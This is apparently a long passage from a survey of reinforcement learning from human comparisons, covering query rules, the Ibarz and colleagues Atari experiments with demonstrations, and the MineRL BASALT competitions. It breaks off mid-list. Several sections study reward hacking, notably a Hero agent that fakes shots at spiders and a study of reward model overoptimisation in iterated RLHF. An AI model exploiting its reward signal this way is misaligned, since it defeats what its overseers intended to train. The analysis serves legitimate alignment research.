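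Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use data that anyone can produce. They record 50,000 steps of an agent acting at random, label each step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on these labels before using any comparisons. They also add the steps to the agent's replay buffer and train the agent briefly, so that the first clips a person sees don't just repeat the random behaviour. Some labels are wrong, since a random agent occasionally does something useful, but the errors are small because random behaviour usually earns close to the minimum reward.

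They added this step to four existing methods, including PEBBLE, and tested them on nine simulated robot tasks. With simulated labels, the step significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and made none significantly worse. They also report success with human teachers in a study of 16 people.

### Scoring whole attempts

A score relates a clip to every other scored clip, rather than to just one other clip as a comparison does. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) uses this idea by having a teacher watch a whole attempt and rate it from 0 to 10. The program then turns the scores into comparisons. With $n$ scores there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 scores give 4,950.

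Those pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 4,950 separate answers. If the teacher scores in half-point steps, there are 21 possible scores, and each one carries at most $\log_2 21$, or 4.4 bits. 100 scores therefore carry at most 440 bits, still over four times the maximum from 100 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues found that people have more trouble scoring consistently than comparing. The score-based method allows for this in two ways. The teacher can see similar earlier attempts and correct old scores. The program also treats two close scores as nearly a tie, so a 7 against a 7.5 affects the reward model much less than a 2 against a 9.

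The method matched or outperformed PEBBLE on two running robots and two Meta-World tasks, although PEBBLE had more than three times as many labels. A scripted teacher gave the scores. Each score covered a 300-step attempt, while each PEBBLE label covered two 50-step clips, so a teacher would have to watch as much behaviour for one score as for three PEBBLE labels. Christiano and colleagues found that, except for very short clips, the time people take to judge a clip is roughly proportional to its length. The method may therefore save a person much less time than the number of labels suggests.

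### Choosing what to ask

Some comparisons are more useful than others. Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer will improve the agent most, but to find it, the program would have to work out how the agent would turn out after every possible answer. Researchers use simpler rules instead, usually based on several reward models trained side by side. Suppose three models predict the probability that a person will prefer the first clip of each pair:

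| Pair | Predictions | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Rule that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Entropy: ask where the prediction is close to 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Disagreement: ask where the models differ most |
| C | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.08 | Optimism: ask where average plus spread is highest |

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement, which did worse than choosing at random on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that entropy and disagreement both beat random choice on the four-legged walker and generally on the harder Meta-World tasks, but made little difference on easier ones.

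The optimistic rule comes from *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It uses labels on behaviour the models already rate highly, which is also the behaviour the agent is about to pursue. In their tests on hard Meta-World tasks, it beat both other rules. On the door-opening task, the entropy rule's success rate averaged 0.1% over training, compared with about 71% for the full method. This may be because a prediction of 0.5 can mean that both clips are equally useless.

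All of these rules can choose questions that people can't answer. When Hejna and Sadigh asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which their models disagreed most, the two clips often looked identical. A simulated labeller can tell two arm positions apart by a tiny difference in reward, but a person can't. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and, in the Meta-World tests with people, chose half of the questions at random.

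### Results with people

Most of the savings so far come from simulated labels. The results with people are fewer and smaller:

| Task | Human labels | Who gave them | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; a researcher for two tasks | Close to training on the true reward | Christiano and colleagues |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Mixed | Christiano and colleagues |
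| Backflip | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright | Christiano and colleagues |
| Backflip | 50 | Researchers | A backflip | Lee and colleagues |
| Waving a front leg | 200 | Researchers | The robot waved the chosen leg | Lee and colleagues |
| Moving an arm to a hidden target | 48 per agent | Four users who knew the field | Better than PEBBLE for every user | Hejna and Sadigh |
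| Closing a window | 64 per agent | One expert user | Better than PEBBLE, which failed | Hejna and Sadigh |

The two backflip results aren't a controlled comparison, because they used different learning algorithms and the researchers judged both by eye. But they suggest that a person who knows what to look for can teach a short movement with very few labels. Lee and colleagues also used 200 human labels to correct a case of reward hacking. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and it learned to use both from the labels.

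Each mistaken label does more harm when there are few labels. In the test with four users, the agent's performance held up when at least three-quarters of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, but declined when fewer did.

### Why fewer labels don't solve exploration

A person can only compare clips that the agent has produced. If an attempt shows visible progress with probability $p$, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts shows any is

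$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Choosing queries well changes neither $p$ nor $n$. Suppose that all twenty rooms in the corridor look alike and only the exit is recognisable. For an agent acting at random, $p$ is then one in 1.1 trillion, and a million attempts have about a one in 1.1 million chance of including a success. If no attempt succeeds, no clip shows a success, so neither the best query rule nor a person who compared every pair could find one.

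If the person can see the room numbers, $p$ rises to a quarter, because a random agent reaches room 2 a quarter of the time. Comparisons can therefore solve a sparse-reward task when progress comes in small steps that the agent sometimes takes by chance and that a person can recognise.

The driving game Enduro rewards the player for passing other cars. Random driving seldom does this, so the standard algorithm learned little from the true score or from simulated labels based on it. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent did better with their labels than with the score. This worked only because the agent was already getting close to other cars.

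The steps of a Meta-World task are more distinct. As Hejna and Sadigh point out, nobody can judge where a robot puts a block until it has learned to grasp the block. They also left out PEBBLE's initial exploration phase because it helped little on these tasks. A running robot quickly covers enough of its possible states by seeking unfamiliar ones, but an arm has to reach and handle one particular object.

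Better exploration can help with the same number of labels. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a bonus for reaching states on which several reward models disagree, and report that on Meta-World it then needs fewer labels and less experience. Nabail and colleagues go further and also train models that predict what the agent's actions will do. Before each action, their program imagines many possible sequences of 7 or 11 steps and looks for the one with the highest value of

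$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat Q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat Q_H$ the predicted value of everything after the last imagined step. The $\sigma$ terms measure how uncertain the models are about the reward, the effects of the actions and the later value, and the $\lambda$ terms set how much each uncertainty counts. The agent takes the first action of the chosen sequence, and the program plans again.

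They tested this on ten Meta-World tasks with 500 to 10,000 simulated labels, depending on the task. With neither the uncertainty bonuses nor the optimistic query rule, the average success rate over training was 62.6%. Adding the bonuses raised it to 69.3%, and adding the query rule as well raised it to 76.1%. On Sweep Into, with 5,000 labels in all three cases, the rates were 1.1%, 11.2% and 36.4%. The bonus for uncertainty about what actions would do seems to matter more than the bonus for uncertain rewards, since dropping the first from the full method lowered the average to 69.8%, while dropping the second lowered it only to 75.5%. These partial versions had only five runs each, and the results varied a lot between runs.

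The query rule added about as much as the bonuses did, but this doesn't show that good questions can replace exploration. The team didn't publish a result for the query rule without any bonuses, and the agent made some progress in these tasks, so there were better clips to find.

Two of the studies report success with sparse rewards, but neither tests a task in which partial progress cannot be seen. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, the agent receives only one score per attempt, but the scripted teacher calculates that score from the total of a detailed reward, so an attempt that gets halfway scores higher than one that gets nowhere.

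The other case is Hejna and Sadigh's maze-like task, in which an agent moves a point past a barrier to a goal. With 200 simulated labels, their agent almost matched SAC trained on the true reward. The agent earns 3 points for reaching the goal, which is why they call the task sparse, but it also earns up to 2 points for getting closer, first to the gap in the barrier and then to the goal. The reward model was also pretrained on data from agents learning to reach other goals.

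The same problem affects most experiments with simulated labels. The labeller usually compares clips using a reward that an ordinary agent can already learn from, so the task has no serious exploration problem. With a truly sparse reward, nearly all clips would earn zero reward and the labeller would call nearly every pair a tie. Christiano and colleagues note that ties never made up a large majority of their Atari data. Their seven games did not include Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or Pitfall.

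## Nine Atari games with both demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether demonstrations could get an agent to the point where comparisons become useful. They combined DQfD with a reward model and trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Six of the games come from Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are very hard to explore without help. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. When they also had five recordings of an expert, they averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

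### The training protocol

The demonstrations are the ones that Hester and colleagues had used, recorded by an expert game tester. There are three to nine episodes (complete games) for each of the nine Atari titles. Training then goes as follows:

1. The agent trains on 20,000 batches of demonstration steps, mainly to copy the expert's actions.
2. The agent plays, and the program picks 500 random pairs of clips from this play.
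3. An annotator compares the clips in each pair. In some experiments, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels.
4. The reward model trains on 50,000 batches of labelled pairs.
5. The agent trains on another 60,000 batches of demonstration steps, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays and learns for 100,000 steps. The annotator compares new pairs of clips from this play, and the reward model trains on 6,250 batches drawn from all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million agent steps.

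The agent trains on the demonstrations twice. In the first round, it learns to imitate the expert, so the annotator doesn't have to compare clips of random play. The agent can't yet learn how valuable the expert's actions were, because the reward model is untrained and predicts small random rewards. By the second round, the reward model has learned from the first labels and can score the recorded steps. Q-learning can then propagate those rewards back to earlier steps in the demonstrations.

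The program makes the automatic labels by pairing each of the 1,000 clips from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labeling the demonstration clip as better. The annotator therefore doesn't have to provide two-thirds of the first 1,500 labels, although some of the automatic labels will be wrong if the expert played badly.

After the first 500 labels, another 6,300 follow at a falling rate, roughly proportional to

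$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the agent has taken. By this formula, about 1,800 of the 6,300 come in the first 5 million steps and only about 250 in the last 5 million. Ibarz and colleagues also tested schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels, or 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 in total.

The replay buffer stores no rewards. The reward model calculates them each time the agent draws a batch, so they stay up to date, as they do in the later PEBBLE algorithm.

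### Fitting a reward to a few thousand labels

The reward model is a small neural network that takes the last four game screens, with the score blacked out, and predicts one reward. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of the 25 predicted rewards. Giving the network the agent's action as well did not improve the results.

A network can easily memorise a few thousand pairs instead of learning what makes a clip good. To prevent this, the program adds noise to the screens, randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and penalises large weights and large predicted rewards. It holds back about 37% of the labelled pairs for testing. The program raises the penalty on weights if the loss on these pairs is more than 50% above the training loss, and lowers it if the gap is under 10%.

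The loss uses $0.9P + 0.05$ in place of each predicted probability $P$ because a tenth of answers are assumed to be random. If the model is certain that the annotator will prefer one clip and the annotator picks the other, the loss is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3, instead of infinity.

Comparisons don't determine the scale or the zero point of the reward, so the program rescales the predictions every 100,000 steps to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The team chose 0.05 by trial, because the agent's training is very sensitive to the size of rewards. The zero point matters less here because the agent isn't told when a game ends, which turns its play into one endless attempt. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward then adds

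$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

to every Q-value, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model and picked pairs of clips at random, because choosing pairs on which several models disagreed did no better and slowed training.

The loss on the labels does not always show whether the reward model is useful. Even a perfect model has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on a tie. If 90% of pairs were ties, the average loss could not fall below $0.9 \times 0.69 = 0.62$. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where ties are common, the loss stayed close to its minimum. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times its minimum, yet the agent learned to drive well. Enduro awards points continuously, so the simulated labeller often prefers one of two nearly identical clips because that clip earned one more point. The reward model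 missed many of these differences but learned the ones that matter, such as crashes.

### Results by game

These are average scores with 6,800 simulated labels:

| Game | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | DQfD with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4 (43 minutes) | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
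| Breakout | 9 (12 minutes) | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 5 (47 minutes) | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5 (37 minutes) | 71,023 | More labels didn't help | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 (20 minutes) | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 3 (20 minutes) | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 5 (12 minutes) | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 5 (84 minutes) | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
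| Seaquest | 7 (64 minutes) | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents in the last column had an unfair advantage because they received the game's own reward at every step. The 6,800 comparisons cover at most $6{,}800 \times 2 \times 25 = 340{,}000$ steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. With so little feedback, the agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons came surprisingly close to DQfD in BeamRider, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and did better than DQfD in Pong and Private Eye.

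Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels did better than one with no demonstrations and six times as many labels. In these four games, extra labels also improved the results once the agent had demonstrations. A person could then compare clips of an agent that was already making progress.

Adding comparisons to demonstrations also improved performance a lot. The agent with both outperformed pure imitation in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye, although the paper's abstract reports seven. In six games it did so under every schedule, including the one with only 1,133 labels.

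In Private Eye, adding comparisons to demonstrations made the results much worse unless the automatic labels were also used. Most clips from this game contain no points, so most comparisons are ties and the reward model learns little from them. An agent trained on such a model can easily drift away from the good play it began with. The automatic labels train the reward model to give higher reward to the situations that the expert reached. They also improved the results in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but worsened them in Breakout, where high scores come from knocking a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball around behind it. The demonstrator never did this, so the labels favoured a weaker style of play.

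Weak demonstrations did the most harm in Enduro. The demonstrator averaged 641, while the agent reached 1,600 without demonstrations and only 1,200 with them. DQfD's margin loss keeps pushing the agent towards the expert's choices, even after the agent has found better ones. For this reason, two reviewers of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues questioned keeping demonstrations in the buffer permanently. The team had tried phasing out the margin loss, which raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Anyone using the method on a new task would therefore need to know whether the agent can outperform the demonstrator.

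The team claims superhuman results in Enduro and Pong. The demonstrator was weak at both, losing at Pong by an average of eight points, and the agent did at least as well in both games without demonstrations. These results show that comparisons can train an agent to outperform a human player, but not that demonstrations are also needed.

Agents performed poorly on Seaquest in every setting. The player's submarine has to surface for air, which the agents never learned to do. The simulated labeller applied a small penalty when a game ended, but an agent that stayed under water gained more from the extra time to shoot enemies than it lost to the penalty. The comparisons also did not capture how many more points the game gives for rescuing a full load of divers than for shooting.

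A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. For Montezuma's Revenge, one of the five episodes is about four minutes of play. Half of the demonstrations gave about the same scores as all of them. But the agent was very sensitive to visual differences between the demonstrations and its own screens. When the team accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the two, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. Adding noise to make the agent more robust only hurt its performance.

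Each setting with simulated labels had three runs. If two settings are equally good, the chance that all three runs of one beat all three runs of the other is

$$2 \times \frac{3!\,3!}{6!} = \frac{1}{10}$$

so across nine games we'd expect about one such clean win by luck alone. The contrast between no progress and thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge is much too large to explain this way. Three runs can't settle whether demonstrations really hurt in Seaquest, where the averages were 1,000 and 500, and Breakout scores varied a lot depending on whether the agent happened to discover tunnelling.

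### Twenty minutes of play and nine hours of labels

The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge last about 20 minutes, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations therefore take less than 4% of the human time, but they allow the agent to make some progress where it otherwise makes none.

Ibarz and colleagues claim that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. To compare games, they scaled each game's scores so that random play is 0 and the best result in any setting is 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons (about 4.5 hours of labelling), even the lowest score across the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons (about nine hours) and no demonstrations.

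The amount of human time saved varies greatly between games. In Q\*bert, 1,133 labels and 84 minutes of demonstrations took about 2.9 hours in total and produced a better result than nine hours of labels alone, a saving of about two-thirds. In Enduro, adding 47 minutes of demonstrations made the result worse. No saving can be calculated for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent made no progress with comparisons alone, however many the team tried.

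These figures count only the minutes of recorded play, not the years of practice behind an expert's performance or any recordings the expert discarded. An hour of a professional game tester's time may also cost more than an hour of a contractor's. The nine hours of labelling are spread over many days. In the experiments with people, the annotators labelled new clips about every six hours, after every 12 rounds of training. At that pace, 500 rounds take more than ten days.

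One reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues asked whether people should spend the labelling time on extra demonstrations instead. The team didn't test this directly, but half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so a few more would probably have added little. However, the nine hours of labelling time would be enough to record about 27 times as much play of Montezuma's Revenge as the agent's demonstrations contained, and nobody knows what effect that would have had.

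### When people replaced the simulated labeller

Most of the labels were simulated, but the team also ran tests with labels from human contractors. These tests used demonstrations and either 3,400 or 6,800 human labels, with no automatic labels. The contractors knew nothing about reinforcement learning and were told to judge only what happened in the clips. Their labels worked better than the simulated ones in BeamRider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most of the other games. The comparison is based on only one run with human labels and three with simulated ones.

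In some of these games, the annotators wanted something different from what the score rewards. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for dying. Suppose that a jump succeeds one time in ten, that success is worth 1, and that people's labels teach the reward model to give −1 for a death. The expected reward for jumping is then

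$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$$

while standing still earns 0. The agent did become passive. An annotator who dislikes deaths is being perfectly reasonable, but an agent that has not yet learned to jump has to die many times before it succeeds.

The annotators also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This had helped in Enduro in earlier experiments by Christiano and colleagues, but here it trapped agents in repetitive, unproductive behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a related problem when people give numerical rewards directly: they often reward intermediate progress and change their standards as the agent changes. A demonstration is a better guide in such cases because it shows the whole route.

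The contractors also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the team added errors at these rates to the simulated labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because so many of its pairs were ties. For example, if only 20 of 1,000 pairs include a clip with points and the other 980 are ties, an annotator who wrongly picks a winner in 5% of the ties and mislabels 5% of the other pairs would produce 49 false preferences from the ties and only 19 correct ones. In a game with frequent rewards, the correct labels would far outnumber the errors.

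Later work suggests that demonstrations can make up for some bad labels. *TREND* (2025) tests a training method designed for unreliable labels by randomly flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of simulated labels, and finds that adding a single expert demonstration further improves success. But random flips don't reproduce people's consistent preference for staying alive, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce that preference.

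*B-Pref* (2021) proposes simulated labellers with several kinds of built-in irrationality, so researchers can keep the speed of simulation without assuming perfect answers. People can also differ from a scoring program without making a mistake. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's true total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect.

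Human and scripted labels sometimes lead to similar scores. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones across seven simulated robot datasets. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a walking robot. The agents learned from recorded data instead of exploring, so we can't infer from the results how human labels would affect a search for rare rewards.

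A reviewer of Ibarz and colleagues' paper worried that the simulated labeller was only helping the agent learn a copy of the game's own reward, which is a fair description of most of the experiments. These experiments show that a few thousand comparisons can teach the agent a reward that already exists, and that demonstrations help when this reward is rare. Because nobody could program a labeller for an undefined reward, they don't show that the method works for one. The comparison of four label schedules and the estimate of halved human time also depend on the simulated labeller.

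### What happened when the labels stopped

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had already produced a good player could be used on its own. They froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than normally trained agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose sharply during training while its true score collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking.

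Leike, a researcher on the project, explains one of these failures in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders. The reward model had learned to give a reward when a shot was about to hit. The agent found it could stand near a spider, start firing and turn away, so it missed but still got the reward. Because the spider survived, the agent could repeat this.

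To see why this pays, suppose that the trick takes 10 steps and earns 1 each time, while killing a spider also earns 1 but the next spider is 100 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the first reward arriving at once, the two strategies are worth

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99^{10}} \approx 10.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1-0.99^{100}} \approx 1.6$$

A small error in the timing of the reward is enough to make the useless behaviour more than six times as valuable. The reward models were generally less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000, which made it possible to exploit errors of this kind.

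If people continue to label clips, they can correct the error. Someone who sees the agent firing and turning away will prefer a clip in which it kills the spider, and the reward model will lower its prediction for the trick. The chance that labelers see the trick depends on how often the agent uses it. Late in training, the full schedule includes about five pairs, or ten clips, every 100,000 steps. If the trick fills half of the agent's play, at least one of the ten clips will almost certainly show it, but the chance is only about 10% if it fills 1%. Labelers will therefore catch a trick that spreads, although it may hurt the agent's play first. The team saw temporary drops in score while predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors, but found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

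This supports Christiano and colleagues' case for ongoing feedback, which they made after their Pong agents learned to rally forever. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adds that timely feedback could become too expensive unless the agent helps decide when it needs feedback, for example when its reward model is uncertain. In these Atari games, however, choosing clips by uncertainty had not improved results.

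There is also evidence that continuing feedback reduces the problem without eliminating it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model in four rounds, each with new comparisons of its latest answers and a new reward model. A much larger model made the comparisons in place of human annotators. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease from round to round, and the results were far better when each new reward model was also trained on all the earlier labels, as in the Atari experiments. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

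The frozen models also affect how we should count human time, because in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, nine hours of labelling produced one trained agent but not a reward function that could safely train another. Unless the program adds automatic labels, the demonstrations train only the agent, and the reward model learns about them indirectly. This may be part of the problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that use demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, because the agent may forget or never use information found only in the demonstrations.

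## Minecraft tasks with no reward function: the BASALT competitions

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set tasks that have no score, unlike the Atari experiments, where researchers hid an existing score from their agents. The tasks took place in Minecraft, an open-world game in which players gather materials and build things. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, and human judges compared the resulting agents. In both years, the winning team combined learned components with hand-written scripts, and none of the top three teams trained its agent on human comparisons. In 2022, even the winning agent performed far worse than human players.

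### Four tasks that a program can't score

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint the instructions from 2022:

- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave and end the attempt inside it. It may not dig its own.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a "photograph" by ending the attempt.
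- **Pen animals.** The agent has five minutes to build a pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village.
- **Build a village house.** The agent has twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and again without doing any harm, and then to show it from all sides.

A program could check whether the agent has poured water, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful. An agent rewarded for pouring could collect the reward by emptying the bucket at its feet, without making a beautiful waterfall. The rules also barred entrants from extracting extra information from the simulator, even to compute a reward during training, because a real task wouldn't provide such information.

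The organisers also left Atari because in many of its games a player who does the wrong thing gets stuck or dies, which reveals the goal (*NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021). Agents driven only by curiosity therefore tend to score well without seeing a reward. Even a constant reward was enough for a simulated hopping robot to reach about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright longer earns more. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can wander for hours without dying, and nothing in the game marks a waterfall as more desirable than a hole in the ground.

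### From comparisons to ratings

To evaluate the agents, the organisers recorded each one in a fixed set of test worlds. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and picked the better one or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these judgments into scores.

TrueSkill represents what it has learned about each agent's skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent 1 beats agent 2 is

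$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\beta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts. The usual settings start every agent at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, with $\beta = 4.17$. If two agents have ratings of 30 and 25, each with a $\sigma$ of 1.5, the first should win about 79% of the time. After each comparison, Bayes' theorem raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, and a surprising result moves them further. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that BASALT's organisers used it to rank finished agents instead of training them.

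The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale. For an agent with rating $x$, they calculated

$$\hat x = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. The 1 prevents tiny differences from deciding the competition. If three agents had ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1, $s$ would be only 0.08, and dividing by it would give the best one a score of 1.2 for a trivial lead. With the 1, it gets 0.1. An agent's final score is its average over the four tasks. It shows only how the agent compares with the others in the same year, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the agents of 2022 were better than those of 2021.

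Before awarding prizes, the organisers retrained the leading agents using the teams' own code. They allowed up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback during training, and each team chose how to divide these among the four tasks. The limits kept the competition affordable and rewarded efficient use of people's time.

### Three ways to win in 2021

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Each task came with 40 to 80 demonstrations, some of which did not complete it. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give these scores for the three winners and for the cloned agent that the organisers supplied as a baseline:

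| Team | Human input to the submitted agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Demonstrations, about 82,000 labelled images, scripts | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Demonstrations | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Demonstrations | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Cloning baseline | Demonstrations | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

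The order of the top three teams is not reliable. The uncertainty in a single task rating was typically about 0.7. If the errors are independent, the average of four task ratings has an uncertainty of up to $0.7/\sqrt{4} = 0.35$, while only 0.12 separates first place from third. The organisers thought a second evaluation might reorder the three. Their lead over the other teams was clearer, since the fourth team scored 0.05.

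KAIROS divided each task into steps by hand, and a hand-written program decided when to move from one step to the next. To pen animals, for example, the agent looks for open ground, builds a pen by repeating a fixed series of actions, walks back to where it last saw animals and tries to lure them in. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes two learned parts, a navigator that imitates how the demonstrators moved and an image classifier that recognises twelve situations, such as facing a cave or standing inside one. To train the classifier, people labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations. Labelling one frame a second would take about 23 hours, but the ten-hour limit did not apply because people labelled the frames before training.

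The agent also needed its position, but the rules hid its coordinates, so the team estimated the position from the agent's actions. A player walks at 4.317 metres a second and the game runs at 20 steps a second, so each step of walking forward adds 0.216 metres to the estimate. The estimate fails when the agent gets stuck. If the agent pushes against a wall for five seconds, the map places it about 22 metres from its true position.

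To find out which parts mattered, the team collected 268 comparisons from seven people. The full agent was rated 25.5, a version with random instead of learned navigation 24.2, a plain clone 20.3 and human players 32.6. With TrueSkill's usual settings, the full agent would beat the random-navigation version only about 58% of the time, and each rating is uncertain by about 1.4. Most of the advantage over cloning therefore came from the scripts and the classifier, which both versions had. On the house task, the random-navigation version was rated higher than the full agent.

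On the waterfall task, the full agent was rated slightly higher than the human players, but the gap was within the margin of error and some of those players had not completed the task. This task also decided the competition. Without it, KAIROS would have averaged −0.05, not far above the baseline's −0.14.

The obsidian team wrote almost nothing by hand and used no labels. It trained its agent by inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that Garg and colleagues had published earlier in 2021. Instead of working out Q-values from rewards, this method adjusts the Q-values directly, and each set of Q-values implies a reward:

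$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

Here $V(s')$ is a smoothed version of the highest Q-value in the next state. Suppose the demonstrator's action has a Q-value of 2, the three actions available next have Q-values of 1, 0 and 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Then $V(s')$ is $\ln(2.72 + 1 + 1) = 1.55$, and the implied reward is $2 - 0.99 \times 1.55$, or about 0.46. Training raises the implied rewards along the demonstrations while holding down the values of states in general. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$.

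This takes a single training loop, whereas older methods alternate between fitting a reward and training a policy. The obsidian agent played the game during training and trained on steps from both the demonstrations and its own replay buffer.

The team also gave the agent a memory by using a recurrent neural network. Without memory, an agent that has just made a waterfall may walk away from it, because its current screen may not show that the job is finished. With memory, the agent learned to stay nearby and end the attempt. Since obsidian used the same method on every task and needed only the supplied demonstrations, its result is better evidence than KAIROS's of what a few dozen recordings can achieve.

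### A reward model that was accurate and useless

NotYourRL started from the method that Ibarz and colleagues had used in Atari, with DQfD for the agent and a reward model trained on comparisons. The team ran short of time, so instead of asking people, it generated all the comparisons by three rules:

1. A clip from a demonstration beats a clip of the agent.
2. A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
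3. A later clip beats an earlier one, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

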